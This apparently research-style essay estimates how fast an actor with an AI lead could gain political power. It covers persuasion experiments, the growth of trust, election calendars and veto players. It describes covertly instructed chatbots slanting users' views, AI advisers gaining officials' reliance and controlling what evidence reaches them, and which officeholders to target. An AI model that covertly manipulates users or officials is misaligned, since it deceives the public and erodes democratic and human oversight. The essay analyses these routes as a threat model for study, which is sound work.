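Few Americans have firm views on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier than in a heated election. But the subject rarely comes up, whereas during an election users may mention the candidates themselves, so the chatbot doesn't need an excuse to discuss them. An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that this matters. When researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to defend social media, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect in the later basic income study. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and close to zero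 after nine weeks.

The models could have been more persuasive. Most participants used only the default, DeepSeek V3.2, and 28 percent tried Claude Sonnet 5 at least once. In a separate test with open conversations, DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. Neither was specially trained to persuade. An AI leader could supply a stronger model that was, but that would not make users talk about the economy more often.

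The researchers also limited the assistant to one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation. A company could allow more, but at a higher risk of discovery. Even under this limit, treated users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their actual use did not measurably fall. A cruder attempt failed in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and people noticed at once.

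Eight weeks is short for a company that could run such a campaign for years, but it is most of a three-month lead. The effect did not clearly grow across the weekly surveys. But the estimate of 1 percentage point is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A shift near the top of that range would decide many close elections.

### How many people a persuader can reach

Suppose 2 percent of voters have an open conversation that moves them by 21 points. The total then moves by

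0.02 × 21 = 0.42 percentage points.

The table repeats the calculation for larger audiences. It also shows what would remain if the effect faded as in the experiments above, to about 40 percent after one month and 15 percent after five to ten months.

| Share of voters who have the conversation | Shift at once (points) | After one month | After five to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
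| 4.3 percent | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 10 percent | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 50 percent | 10.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |

The second row is the share of American adults who used Claude in a given week in April 2026, according to a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos. The last is roughly the share who use any chatbot, so reaching them all would require several competing companies to cooperate. All the rows are generous, because the 21 points come from people who heard arguments against their own view, and talking to existing supporters wins no new votes. Building support was also harder than eroding it. The open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22.

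By the same arithmetic, if a covert campaign moved each user by 1 point, 42 percent of voters would have to use the altered chatbot for the campaign to have the same effect as open conversations with 2 percent of voters.

AI removes one limit on reach, the supply of persuaders. Talking to 2 percent of an electorate of 100 million would take two million conversations, as many as 200 of the professional canvassers in the experiment hold in their entire careers. Copies of a model could hold them all within days if two million people agreed to talk. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) regards getting people's attention as the difficult part. The costs Simon quotes support this. Including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is smaller than one would expect if human labour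 were the main expense.

Reach also varies much more than persuasiveness. Ben Tappin, who worked on several of these experiments, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. So a leader in AI would gain more from reaching more people than from making its messages more persuasive.

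Few people currently discuss politics with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about as much as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of people who discuss politics is higher than the share of conversations about it, because each person has many conversations. But political conversations are concentrated among some users. In the basic-income experiment, the mentions averaged about 2.2 per treated person. If they had been spread at random, they would have reached nearly nine in ten people, but they reached six in ten.

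Several things could raise the share. Elections help a little, since Free Systems found that a state primary increased the political share of conversations by about 20 percent. Control of the interface helps more, since the news story and suggested topics almost doubled exposure in three weeks. A campaign can also contact people first, by text message or on social media, although platforms can demand proof of identity and most people ignore strangers. Velez and colleagues emailed almost five million voters, offering to pay them to join a study lasting months, and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. A single short chat would surely attract more people, but most of those invited may still not respond.

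So far there is little sign of these effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its results should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's advantage in the lab probably does not carry over to the real world, but stresses that nobody can measure this well. The lack of visible results is evidence against large effects but only weak evidence against small ones, because no election result would reveal a shift of 0.4 points, and the effects of two campaigns using similar models might cancel out.

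### Persuading a few office-holders

Reaching many people matters much less when a few can make the decision. If a committee divides five to four, changing the mind of one member of the majority reverses the result. An AI could spend hours trying to persuade each member, and it wouldn't need them to be among the few users who bring up politics on their own.

An AI may also have more ways to persuade office-holders than voters. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that serves both their interests and one's own, and show them the evidence. Most voters have only a vote to offer, but a minister has a budget, appointments to fill and a career to protect. So an AI has more possible bargains to find with a minister, and it needs no psychological tricks to propose them.

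None of the experiments described here tested AI persuasion on officials. The participants were paid members of the public talking to strangers, whereas officials hear from aides and party colleagues they have known for years. Officials also tend to know their subject, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders fell from 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants to 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale may not change an official's decision if the official started firmly opposed. The petition results suggest looking first for officials who already agree but have not acted, provided they trust the AI enough to listen.

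## How long do people and officials take to trust a new source or adviser?

People use an AI when they ask it something, rely on it when they act on the answer without checking, and trust it when they believe it is competent and honest. A minister's aide may use a chatbot every day but check every line, or distrust it and still pass on its briefing unchecked because the meeting starts in ten minutes. Political influence depends on reliance, so an AI can gain influence before people tell pollsters that they trust it.

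### How fast use and trust have grown

Repeated polls can show how quickly attitudes change. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The other figures in the table are for the US only and come from Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

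| What people said | Earlier | Later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past week (Reuters Institute) | 18% | 34% | about a year |
| Asked AI for advice in the past week (Reuters Institute) | 6% | 11% | about a year |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes (Haner) | 9% | 15% | about a year |
| Have used AI to research a topic (Quinnipiac) | 37% | 51% | 11 months |
| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac) | 22% | 21% | 11 months |
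| At least somewhat confident that AI information is reliable (AP-NORC) | 35% | 50% | two years |
| Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% | 27% | about a year |

AI use grew quickly everywhere, but strong trust hardly grew at all. Mild confidence rose by about 0.6 points a month, which would add 2 points during a three-month lead and 7.5 during a twelve-month one. The whole improvement came after the summer of 2024. AP-NORC (2023) had found that 61 percent of Americans were not confident in chatbots' information, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2024* (2024) found that 64 percent were not confident in chatbots or AI search results.

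People who use AI are much more likely to trust it than people who don't, a difference that national averages don't show. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 80 percent of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20 percent of people who never use it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, but it measured trust only once, so it can't rule out that people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it.

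A rough calculation supports the second explanation. If using AI created trust at the rates NORC found, the growth in AI use between April and November 2025 should have raised the share of Americans with some trust from about 43 to 51 percent. Quinnipiac found no rise over a period that included those months, although its question set a higher threshold for trust.

Surveys seldom measure reliance. The best clue is that 9 percent of people across 27 countries and territories get news from chatbots, and fewer than half of those users (4 percent of everyone surveyed) say they always or often click through to the original source. Some of the others may check the answers in another way.

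Only 8 percent of Americans had turned to chatbots for voting information by three weeks before the 2026 midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 21 percent, but that included people who only planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. When Americans want to check a story about the midterms, 37 percent start with an internet search and 4 percent with a chatbot.

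Search engines now show AI-written answers too, and this is probably a faster way to reach people than chatbots. In the six-country survey, 54 percent had seen such an answer in the past week, more than had used any chatbot. Half of those who had seen one trusted them, though many said they still checked answers about health or politics. A company that controls a product people already rely on can put a new source in front of them without first persuading them to use it.

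People also take advice from AI without much trusting it. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* found that one in five people who sought financial guidance had used AI. Yet fewer than one in three Americans have confidence in AI's financial advice, compared with 79 percent for human advisers, according to Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026). The available alternatives also matter, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to medical care. Senior officials have plenty of human advisers, so they have less need to rely on a source they doubt.

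### How trust forms and breaks

A track record takes time because someone has to check it. Suppose an official wants to be 95 percent sure that an adviser is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. If every answer so far has been right, the official needs *n* answers, where

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 59. An aide who checks five facts a day gets there in 12 working days. For decisions whose results appear once a month, such as whether a negotiating tactic worked, it takes almost five years. In practice few people wait that long. They see that an AI summarises bills accurately and assume that it also judges coalition partners well. An AI adviser could win reliance on large questions within weeks in this way, although the small questions provide rather little evidence about the large ones.

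Vouching is quicker because the official can rely on a track record that someone else has already checked. AI has little credibility of its own. In AP-NORC's survey, 49 percent of Americans said they were very likely to consider something factual if scientists had verified it, compared with 9 percent if an AI had. Officials will therefore give an AI's advice more weight when a respected aide repeats it, and more still if the aide doesn't mention that it came from an AI.

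People can distrust a source they consider competent if they doubt its motives. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical or financial advice than people do fell between 2023 and 2026, yet trust in businesses that use AI also fell in the last of those years. Quinnipiac found that the share who think the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent in 11 months. According to AP-NORC (2026), the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from American federal agencies fell from 72 to 41 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26 to 49 percent. The presidency changed hands in between, which probably explains more of these shifts than any change in the accuracy of the agencies' statistics.

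Officials also react to a supplier's motives. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody had accused the model of giving bad advice. The order came in a day, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the software. Anthropic challenged the order in court.

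Psychologists have long held that people lose trust faster than they gain it. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nearby nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad news had a much larger effect than the good. Part of this asymmetry is rational. If the adviser in the calculation above makes one mistake, the official needs 93 answers instead of 59 to reach the same confidence.

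People's use of a new source is more durable than their trust in it. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, yet the number who get news this way keeps growing. Use also held up in the eight-week field experiment, despite slightly worse ratings.

### Taking advice from an algorithm that has erred

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using data from their applications. Before the paid round, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own. Those who had watched the model, and so seen it make mistakes, were much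 less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than they did. Choosing their own forecasts usually earned them less, because people's errors on this task were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted school pupils' test scores, knowing that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. About a third chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with roughly three quarters when they could make small adjustments. A minister may therefore come to rely on an AI sooner if it drafts three options to amend than if it gives a single answer, and whoever writes the options still decides most of what the minister considers.

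People who have not just watched an algorithm fail can be quite receptive. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then received identical advice. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. In a later experiment, however, national security professionals in the American government gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

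That last result suggests that officials may be harder to reach than the public. But the algorithms in these studies only produced numbers. A modern AI can also explain its reasoning, answer objections and admit a mistake, so people may respond differently to its errors.

### How long governments took to adopt AI

Officials adopted AI tools slowly at first, then much faster. The US House of Representatives shows how long administrators can delay a tool. In April 2023 the House's digital service obtained 40 ChatGPT licences to test. That June, administrators approved only the paid version, and only for research and without confidential data. In March 2024 they banned Microsoft's Copilot because it might leak House data to outside servers. In September 2025, 29 months after the first trial and 18 months after the ban, the Speaker announced Copilot for up to 6,000 staff.

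Security clearance took about as long. Microsoft spent 18 months building a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet, and switched it on in May 2024. The service received authorisation for top-secret work eight months later, in January 2025. By then GPT-4 was almost two years old and well behind the best public models.

Determined leaders can shorten these waits. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone footage, with a memo in April 2017 and was using it in the Middle East that December. It signed contracts with four AI companies in July 2025 and opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its whole workforce, that December. More than a million people had used the service within about two months. Buying AI had also become easier because several companies were offering their products to federal agencies for a dollar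 or less. In January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

A supplier new to government might need from five months to more than two years to gain approval, which is too long for a three-month AI lead and probably too long for a six-month one. A new model from an approved supplier might need a month if government staff already use that supplier's service. Almost all of the political route's speed at this stage therefore comes from trust and access that the leader built before the lead began.

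These times measure how long it took to get access, and most of the use is routine work such as summarising and drafting. Britain's government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day. That figure doesn't show whether Copilot changed any decisions.

Senior people can skip procurement by using a chatbot on their own phones. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked it and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics objected at once, and his office replied that he did not enter sensitive information. A second opinion is a limited role because it leaves human advisers in place.

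Officials can still come to rely on AI through their staff, without ever deciding to trust it. In late 2025, police in the English West Midlands supported a ban on visiting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv with evidence that included a match Copilot had invented. Someone had used Copilot for research, nobody had checked the result, and the claim carried the authority of the people who passed it up the hierarchy. The chief constable left his post in January 2026. Staff can block an AI from reaching a politician, but they give it a chance to influence the politician if they let it write their summaries.

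### Would superhuman competence earn reliance within months?

The scenario in which an AI adviser turns a politician against an aide started an argument about how much officials would rely on such a system. The scenario assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. Such an AI would gain trust by being right in many different areas, without needing exceptional rhetoric. It would also summarise the documents and conversations that reach the politician, so it would control much of the evidence the politician used to judge it. Competition would push officials to rely on it, because those who insisted on checking everything would fall behind rivals who did not.

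A critic of the scenario compares AIs with technical advisers, who often have their own aims and tend to exaggerate the threats they study. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much and sometimes too little. The advisers have considerable influence but don't always get their way, and democracies have survived them. On this view, AI advisers would be a familiar problem unless events became too complicated for politicians to follow, even with rival advisers debating in front of them.

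The author replies that human advisers have been tolerable because one adviser could not easily influence many decision-makers at once and the politician still did most of the important thinking, which may not be true with AIs. The critic concedes that officials would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy to AIs as capable as the author has in mind, but attributes this to the AIs' competence rather than to persuasion. The two therefore disagree less than they first seem to. How much officials would defer depends largely on whether such an AI arrives during the lead, since they would have no reason to defer that much to one that is merely very good.

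Human advisers have occasionally had more influence than the comparison implies. C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961) describes how the physicist Frederick Lindemann estimated in 1942 how many German homes British bombers could destroy. Two other eminent scientists calculated that his figure was five or six times too high, but the government accepted it. Lindemann had been Winston Churchill's friend for about twenty years. In the 1930s, when Churchill was out of office, Lindemann had lost an argument with much the same opponents over how to defend Britain from air attack. His influence depended on having a patron in power, and on a friendship that had taken far longer to build than any AI lead would last. An AI might earn comparable confidence sooner, because it can help with hundreds of small tasks a week, but it would still need a patron in power.

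User counts cannot settle the dispute, because they record log-ins rather than decisions. A better test would follow officials through their first year with an AI adviser and record what they do when it contradicts their own staff. If competence earns general reliance, the weight they give its advice should climb towards 1 (full adoption) within months, on appointments and political priorities as well as technical details. If AIs are like technical advisers, the weight should level off well below 1 and stay low on questions where officials think their own judgment is best.

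Researchers could also run exercises in which volunteer officials receive advice with a consistent slant, and measure how many weeks pass before anyone notices. How offices respond to real mistakes will also provide evidence. An office that drops its AI after one public embarrassment treats it as dispensable. But if the office starts using it again within two weeks because work has piled up, it already relies on the AI, whatever its staff say about trust.

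## How do election dates and terms of office limit the pace?

A politician who loses every supporter overnight usually stays in office until the next election. Terms of office therefore set a minimum wait for anyone who hopes to gain power by persuading the public. The length of that wait depends on the constitution and on how far away the next election is.

### Fixed, staggered and flexible terms

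In a fixed-term system, the law sets the election dates and nobody can bring them forward. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. The *Twentieth Amendment* (GPO, 2022) ends terms in Congress at noon on 3 January and a president's term at noon on 20 January.

The US Senate also has staggered terms. Senators serve six years, and the Constitution divides them into three classes, one of which faces the voters every two years (Ballotpedia, *Classes of United States Senators*). Someone who won every Senate race in a given year would gain only about a third of the seats, though that can be enough to change control. Republicans had a 53–47 majority before the November 2026 midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate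 Seats. Is That Enough?* (2026).

In a parliamentary system, the government needs majority support in parliament and can fall whenever it loses that support. Many parliamentary systems also allow early dissolution, which ends a parliament's term ahead of schedule and triggers new elections. ConstitutionNet, a website for people who draft constitutions, describes dissolution as a way to break deadlocks by appealing to the voters.

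The law usually requires a gap between dissolving parliament and the vote so that parties can prepare. Most of the limits below come from the Venice Commission's *Report on Choosing the Date of an Election* (2007), a survey of 48 states by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. Some countries have changed their rules since then.

| Country | Legal gap between dissolution and vote | Latest early election |
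|---|---|---|
| Japan | at most 40 days | 16 days (2026) |
| France | 20 to 40 days | 21 days (2024) |
| Estonia | 20 to 40 days | none recently |
| Cyprus | 30 to 40 days | none recently |
| United Kingdom | 25 working days | 35 days (2024) |
| Serbia | 45 to 60 days | 46 days (2026) |
| Germany | at most 60 days | 58 days (2025) |
| Finland | 50 to 75 days | none recently |

All these gaps are shorter than a three-month AI lead, but incumbents normally choose a date that suits them. Japan's 16-day gap was the shortest since the Second World War, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Dissolved for Feb. 8 Election*. CSIS's *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election* reports that the ruling bloc won 352 seats, while the main opposition party, newly formed through a merger, fell to 49. In Britain, research cited in the Institute for Government's *Calling a general election* found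 that prime ministers who pick the date gain an average bonus of 6 percent in vote share and 12 percent in seat share.

Public pressure alone can take a long time to produce an election. Serbia's president dissolved parliament on 9 September 2026, according to IANS's *Serbian President dissolves parliament, calls snap elections for Oct 25* (2026). This was 22 months after the fatal collapse of a railway station canopy, which set off mass protests against his government.

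A very short campaign would help an AI persuader by leaving opinions little time to drift back before the vote, but it would also leave little time to reach people. An incumbent who knew the date in advance could prepare, so the incumbent's AI supplier would gain more than an outsider.

Forming a new government after an election can also take months. Germany's coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024 and the country voted on 23 February 2025, but the new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, took office on 6 May, six months after the collapse.

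### The United States and Britain after 6 December 2026

Suppose that on 6 December 2026, a month after the US midterms, an actor became persuasive enough to win any election. A three-month lead would end on 6 March 2027, a six-month lead on 6 June and a twelve-month lead on 6 December 2027. The table shows when each part of government could next change hands through the actor's efforts.

| Part of government | Earliest change | Months after the start |
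|---|---|---|
| US House, all seats | 3 January 2029 | 25 |
| US Senate, first third | 3 January 2029 | 25 |
| US president | 20 January 2029 | 25.5 |
| US Senate, second third | 3 January 2031 | 49 |
| US Senate, last third | 3 January 2033 | 73 |
| US federal judges | no date, since they serve for life | – |
| UK House of Commons, latest regular election | 15 August 2029 | 32 |
| UK House of Commons, if the prime minister dissolves it on 10 December | 21 January 2027 | 1.5 |
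| UK prime minister, through a party contest as quick as the last one | 4 January 2027 | 1 |

A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, but voters chose it before the actor could influence them. The next regular federal elections are on 7 November 2028, eleven months after a twelve-month lead would end. Even if the actor then won the presidency and all 34 Senate seats up for election, it would need the support of 16 of the remaining senators, plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote, to control the chamber.

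The courts would change even more slowly. A seat opens only when a judge dies, leaves or is removed, and then the president must nominate a successor for the Senate to confirm. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center, quoted in Stevenson's article, thinks the new Senate may consider almost none of President Trump's nominees in the next two years.

The start date matters a great deal here, and 6 December 2026 is close to the worst one possible. An actor that gained the same ability in early September would have been in time for the midterms, and its candidates would have taken their seats four months later. House elections come every 24 months and the winners take office two months after the vote. If a lead of *m* months starts at a random time, the chance that it includes both events is

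(*m* − 2)/24.

For the presidency, with 48 months between elections and two and a half months before the inauguration, the chance is (*m* − 2.5)/48.

| AI lead | Chance of electing and seating a new House | Chance of electing and seating a president |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 17% | 7% |
| 12 months | 42% | 20% |

These figures are generous because they assume the actor could win an election held the day after it gained its ability. If it first needed two months to campaign, a three-month lead would give it no chance.

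Britain holds regular elections less often than America. Under the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022*, a Parliament dissolves automatically five years after it first meets, so the next general election must take place by 15 August 2029. The House of Lords has no elections, and judges serve until they are 75.

Britain could be much faster because one person can bring the election forward. The prime minister asks the King to dissolve Parliament and doesn't need the cabinet's approval. The courts cannot question the decision, and no monarch in modern times is known to have refused. If Parliament were dissolved on 10 December, the timetable of 25 working days, allowing for Christmas and New Year, would put the vote on 21 January 2027.

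The actor would still have to persuade the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to call an early election. His Labour Party has 403 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and need not face the voters until 2029, so he would risk a large majority for little obvious gain. Theresa May called an early election in 2017 to enlarge her majority and lost it.

A party can also change the prime minister without a general election, as Labour did in 2026. Andy Burnham, who was then outside Parliament, won a by-election in Makerfield on 18 June. Four days later, Keir Starmer conceded that he had lost the support of Labour MPs and said he would step down (Pylas, 2026, *How Keir Starmer will be replaced as UK prime minister*). Nominations opened on 9 July, and 322 Labour MPs backed Burnham on the first day (The Straits Times, 2026, *Andy Burnham on track to be British PM*). He took office on 20 July, 28 days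 after Starmer's announcement. If Burnham announced his resignation on 7 December and the handover also took 28 days, his successor would take office on 4 January.

Labour's rules allow a challenge when a fifth of its MPs, currently 81, nominate a rival. An actor with overwhelming persuasive ability could plausibly talk to all of them in a week. But the 28 days of Starmer's departure were only the last stage of the process. Labour had dismal poll ratings and had lost many council seats in May, and its MPs already had a popular replacement in mind. Someone who wanted to remove a secure prime minister would first have to create such discontent or happen to find it.

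The British system therefore allows a change of leader within any of the three leads, while the American election calendar allows none within twelve months of this start date. In Britain, the timing depends on whether a few people want to act, and the legal process adds only a few weeks.

### How often leaders lose office early

Leaders also leave office between regular elections. The table gives some of the clearest records, and they differ widely between countries.

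| Route | Record | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Impeachment, United States | four impeachments of three presidents, no removals | Trump's 2021 trial ended a month after the House vote |
| Impeachment, South Korea | three presidents impeached, two removed | 91 and 111 days from parliament's vote to removal |
| No-confidence vote, United Kingdom | one government since 1945, in 1979 | 36 days from the vote to the election |
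| No-confidence vote, Spain | one prime minister under the 1978 constitution, in 2018 | one week from the motion to the vote |
| Recall vote, Latin America | presidents of Venezuela, Bolivia and Mexico faced one, and all survived | no removals |
| Resignation, United States | one president, Richard Nixon in 1974 | 26 months after the Watergate break-in |
| Change of party leader, United Kingdom | five prime ministers since 2016 | 5 days to two months from announcement to successor |

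Impeachment is the least promising American route. The Democrats' victory has revived talk of impeaching President Trump a third time, as in *A Third Impeachment?* (Singh, 2026). A simple majority of the House can impeach, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. If they succeeded, the vice president would take over and the presidency would stay with the same party.

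South Korea's two removals of presidents were faster and led to new elections. Parliament impeached Park Geun-hye in December 2016, the constitutional court removed her the following March, and her successor took office in May. The second removal, after a brief declaration of martial law in 2024, took slightly longer from impeachment to a new president. Both would have fitted into a six-month lead, though each followed a scandal or crisis that had turned much of the country against the president.

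British party contests are the most frequent of these events. Burnham is the seventh prime minister since 2016, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026), and only one of the six changes followed a general election. The other five averaged one every two years. At that rate, an actor with a twelve-month lead would see such a change about half the time, and an actor with a three-month lead about one time in eight.

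By-elections rarely remove a leader directly, but they can trigger a removal, as the one in Makerfield did. In the United States they mainly affect majorities, and they do so slowly. House seats stayed vacant for an average of 138 days between 2013 and 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Vacancies in the 119th United States Congress (2025-2026)*. Ritchie (2023) found that the average vacancy had almost doubled over 25 years, partly because some governors delay elections that the other party would probably win. One Florida seat was empty for 287 days.

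Senate vacancies averaged only six days. In 46 states the governor may appoint a temporary senator, according to Ballotpedia's *Filling vacancies in the U.S. Senate*. This is one of the few ways to change who holds a federal office within days, and the actor would need to persuade only the governor. But a senator must first die or resign, and one seat matters only when the parties are nearly level. As an example of a seat that mattered, the Congressional Institute (2022) cites Scott Brown's 2010 special election victory, which endangered President Obama's health care law.

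Defections could be quicker than any of these, because a legislator can change party in an afternoon. In 2001 a single senator, Jim Jeffords, left the Republicans and gave the Democrats control of the Senate. In the new Congress, Republicans would need six Democratic defectors to control the Senate, with the vice president breaking ties, and 42 to control the House. Casey Burgat, a political scientist whom Stevenson interviewed, expects influence to move "from individual holdouts to groups of them". The midterms therefore made it harder to sway the Senate by persuading one senator, at least on votes that need only a simple majority.

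### Persuading the people already in office

The most serious objection to judging the political route by the electoral calendar is that an actor can begin influencing officeholders on any day. If it only needs a minister to sign something, it doesn't have to wait for an election to replace the minister. A fixed term even helps an adviser who has already won an incumbent's confidence. An AI that a US president trusts in December 2026 can expect that president to stay in office for another 25 months, whereas an adviser to a British prime minister could lose access within weeks if the prime minister is replaced.

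Elections that are still far off can also make incumbents easier to influence. When Labour MPs abandoned Starmer, their own seats were safe until as late as 2029. Burnham had just raised the party's share of the vote in Makerfield to nearly 55 percent, and many MPs evidently thought he could save their seats. An actor that could change what politicians expected at the next election might therefore change their behaviour years in advance. Prime ministers use the same fear of losing seats when they threaten to call an election to keep their own party in line.

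Stevenson expects possible candidates for the 2028 U.S. presidential election to feel pressure to please Democratic primary voters. Several new Democratic senators represent states that usually vote Republican. Long before anyone votes, an actor could offer these politicians something they want, such as evidence about which positions would win votes.

But that pressure is weak where the actor needs it most. President Trump can do more alone than any other official, but he has the least personal reason to fear voters because the Constitution bars him from running again. Most senators who won in November 2026 won't face voters again until 2032. House members feel the pressure sooner, because their primaries begin in early 2028, but each has only one vote out of 435.

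A politician near an election moves towards positions that seem likely to win votes. This helps an actor whose aim is popular, or too obscure for voters to notice. It hurts one that wants something voters dislike, such as giving an AI company control of a public service. Opponents, lobbyists and donors also know the election date, so they will press the same incumbents at the same time.

The actor could try to make its aim popular first, but in the persuasion experiments most of the AI's effect faded within months. An incumbent who understood this could ignore a shift in the polls in December 2026, expecting most of it to disappear long before the November 2028 election. The actor would have to keep persuading the public or rely on politicians overreacting to the polls, as they often do.

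The objection therefore supports part of the claim. It gives little support to the version in which an AI leader wins power by persuading voters, because in the American example no regular federal election falls within even a twelve-month lead. It gives much more support to the version in which the actor already advises people in office, since they can act before the next election and some of them have reason to please whoever can help them win it. An actor without that access would first face the access and trust lags.

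## How do institutions and regime type set the speed of policy?

An official can act on advice the same day, but only on matters they may decide alone. Most laws, regulations and treaties need several people or bodies to agree, and they pass through steps that take a set time. The decision lag therefore depends on who has to agree, what they want and how many steps the procedure has.

### Who has to agree

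The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of policy change around veto players, the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before a policy can change (Tsebelis 2000, *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*). Each accepts only policies it prefers to the status quo, so policy can change only if at least one alternative is acceptable to all of them.

Suppose three veto players must agree on how strictly to regulate AI, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). Current law is at 4, and each player prefers whichever policy is closer to its own ideal.

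| Player's ideal policy | Policies the player prefers to 4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | between 0 and 4 |
| 5 | between 4 and 6 |
| 8 | anything above 4 |

The player at 2 will accept only looser rules, and the other two will accept only stricter ones, so no change can pass. If someone persuades the player at 2 to move to 5, all three will accept anything between 4 and 6.

Persuading one player may therefore be enough, but only if that player is blocking the change. If the persuader had moved the player at 8 to 5 instead, the player at 2 would still have rejected every stricter rule. Moving the blocking player only part of the way can also fail. If the player at 2 moved to 3.9, it would still refuse any stricter rule, whereas at 4.5 it would accept any stricter rule up to 5.

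A concession might secure a player's agreement when argument fails. Moving the law from 4 to 5 takes it one unit further from the player at 2, who may still agree in return for something worth more than one unit, such as support for another bill. Binder's mutually useful bargains work this way, and they need not change anyone's opinion of the law.

Stopping a change is easier than causing one. After the player at 2 has moved to 5, an opponent can restore the deadlock by winning over any one of the three. A company that profits from the absence of AI rules gets what it wants as soon as one veto player blocks them. The political route is therefore fastest for an actor that wants governments to do nothing, although inaction alone does not give that actor command of factories or armies.

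Whoever writes the proposal also has an advantage, because they can choose their favourite point within the overlap. If the overlap runs from 4 to 6, the player at 8 would propose something just under 6, while a player at 5 would propose 5. Tsebelis argues that Congress usually has this advantage in the United States and the government has it in parliamentary systems. An adviser to the British cabinet can therefore shape a bill more directly than an adviser to the American president can.

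The United States has three veto players, namely the House, the Senate and the president. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a minority can block a bill by keeping the debate open (a filibuster). The Democrats hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 they need, and President Trump could still veto whatever they passed. Britain normally has a single veto player, the governing party.

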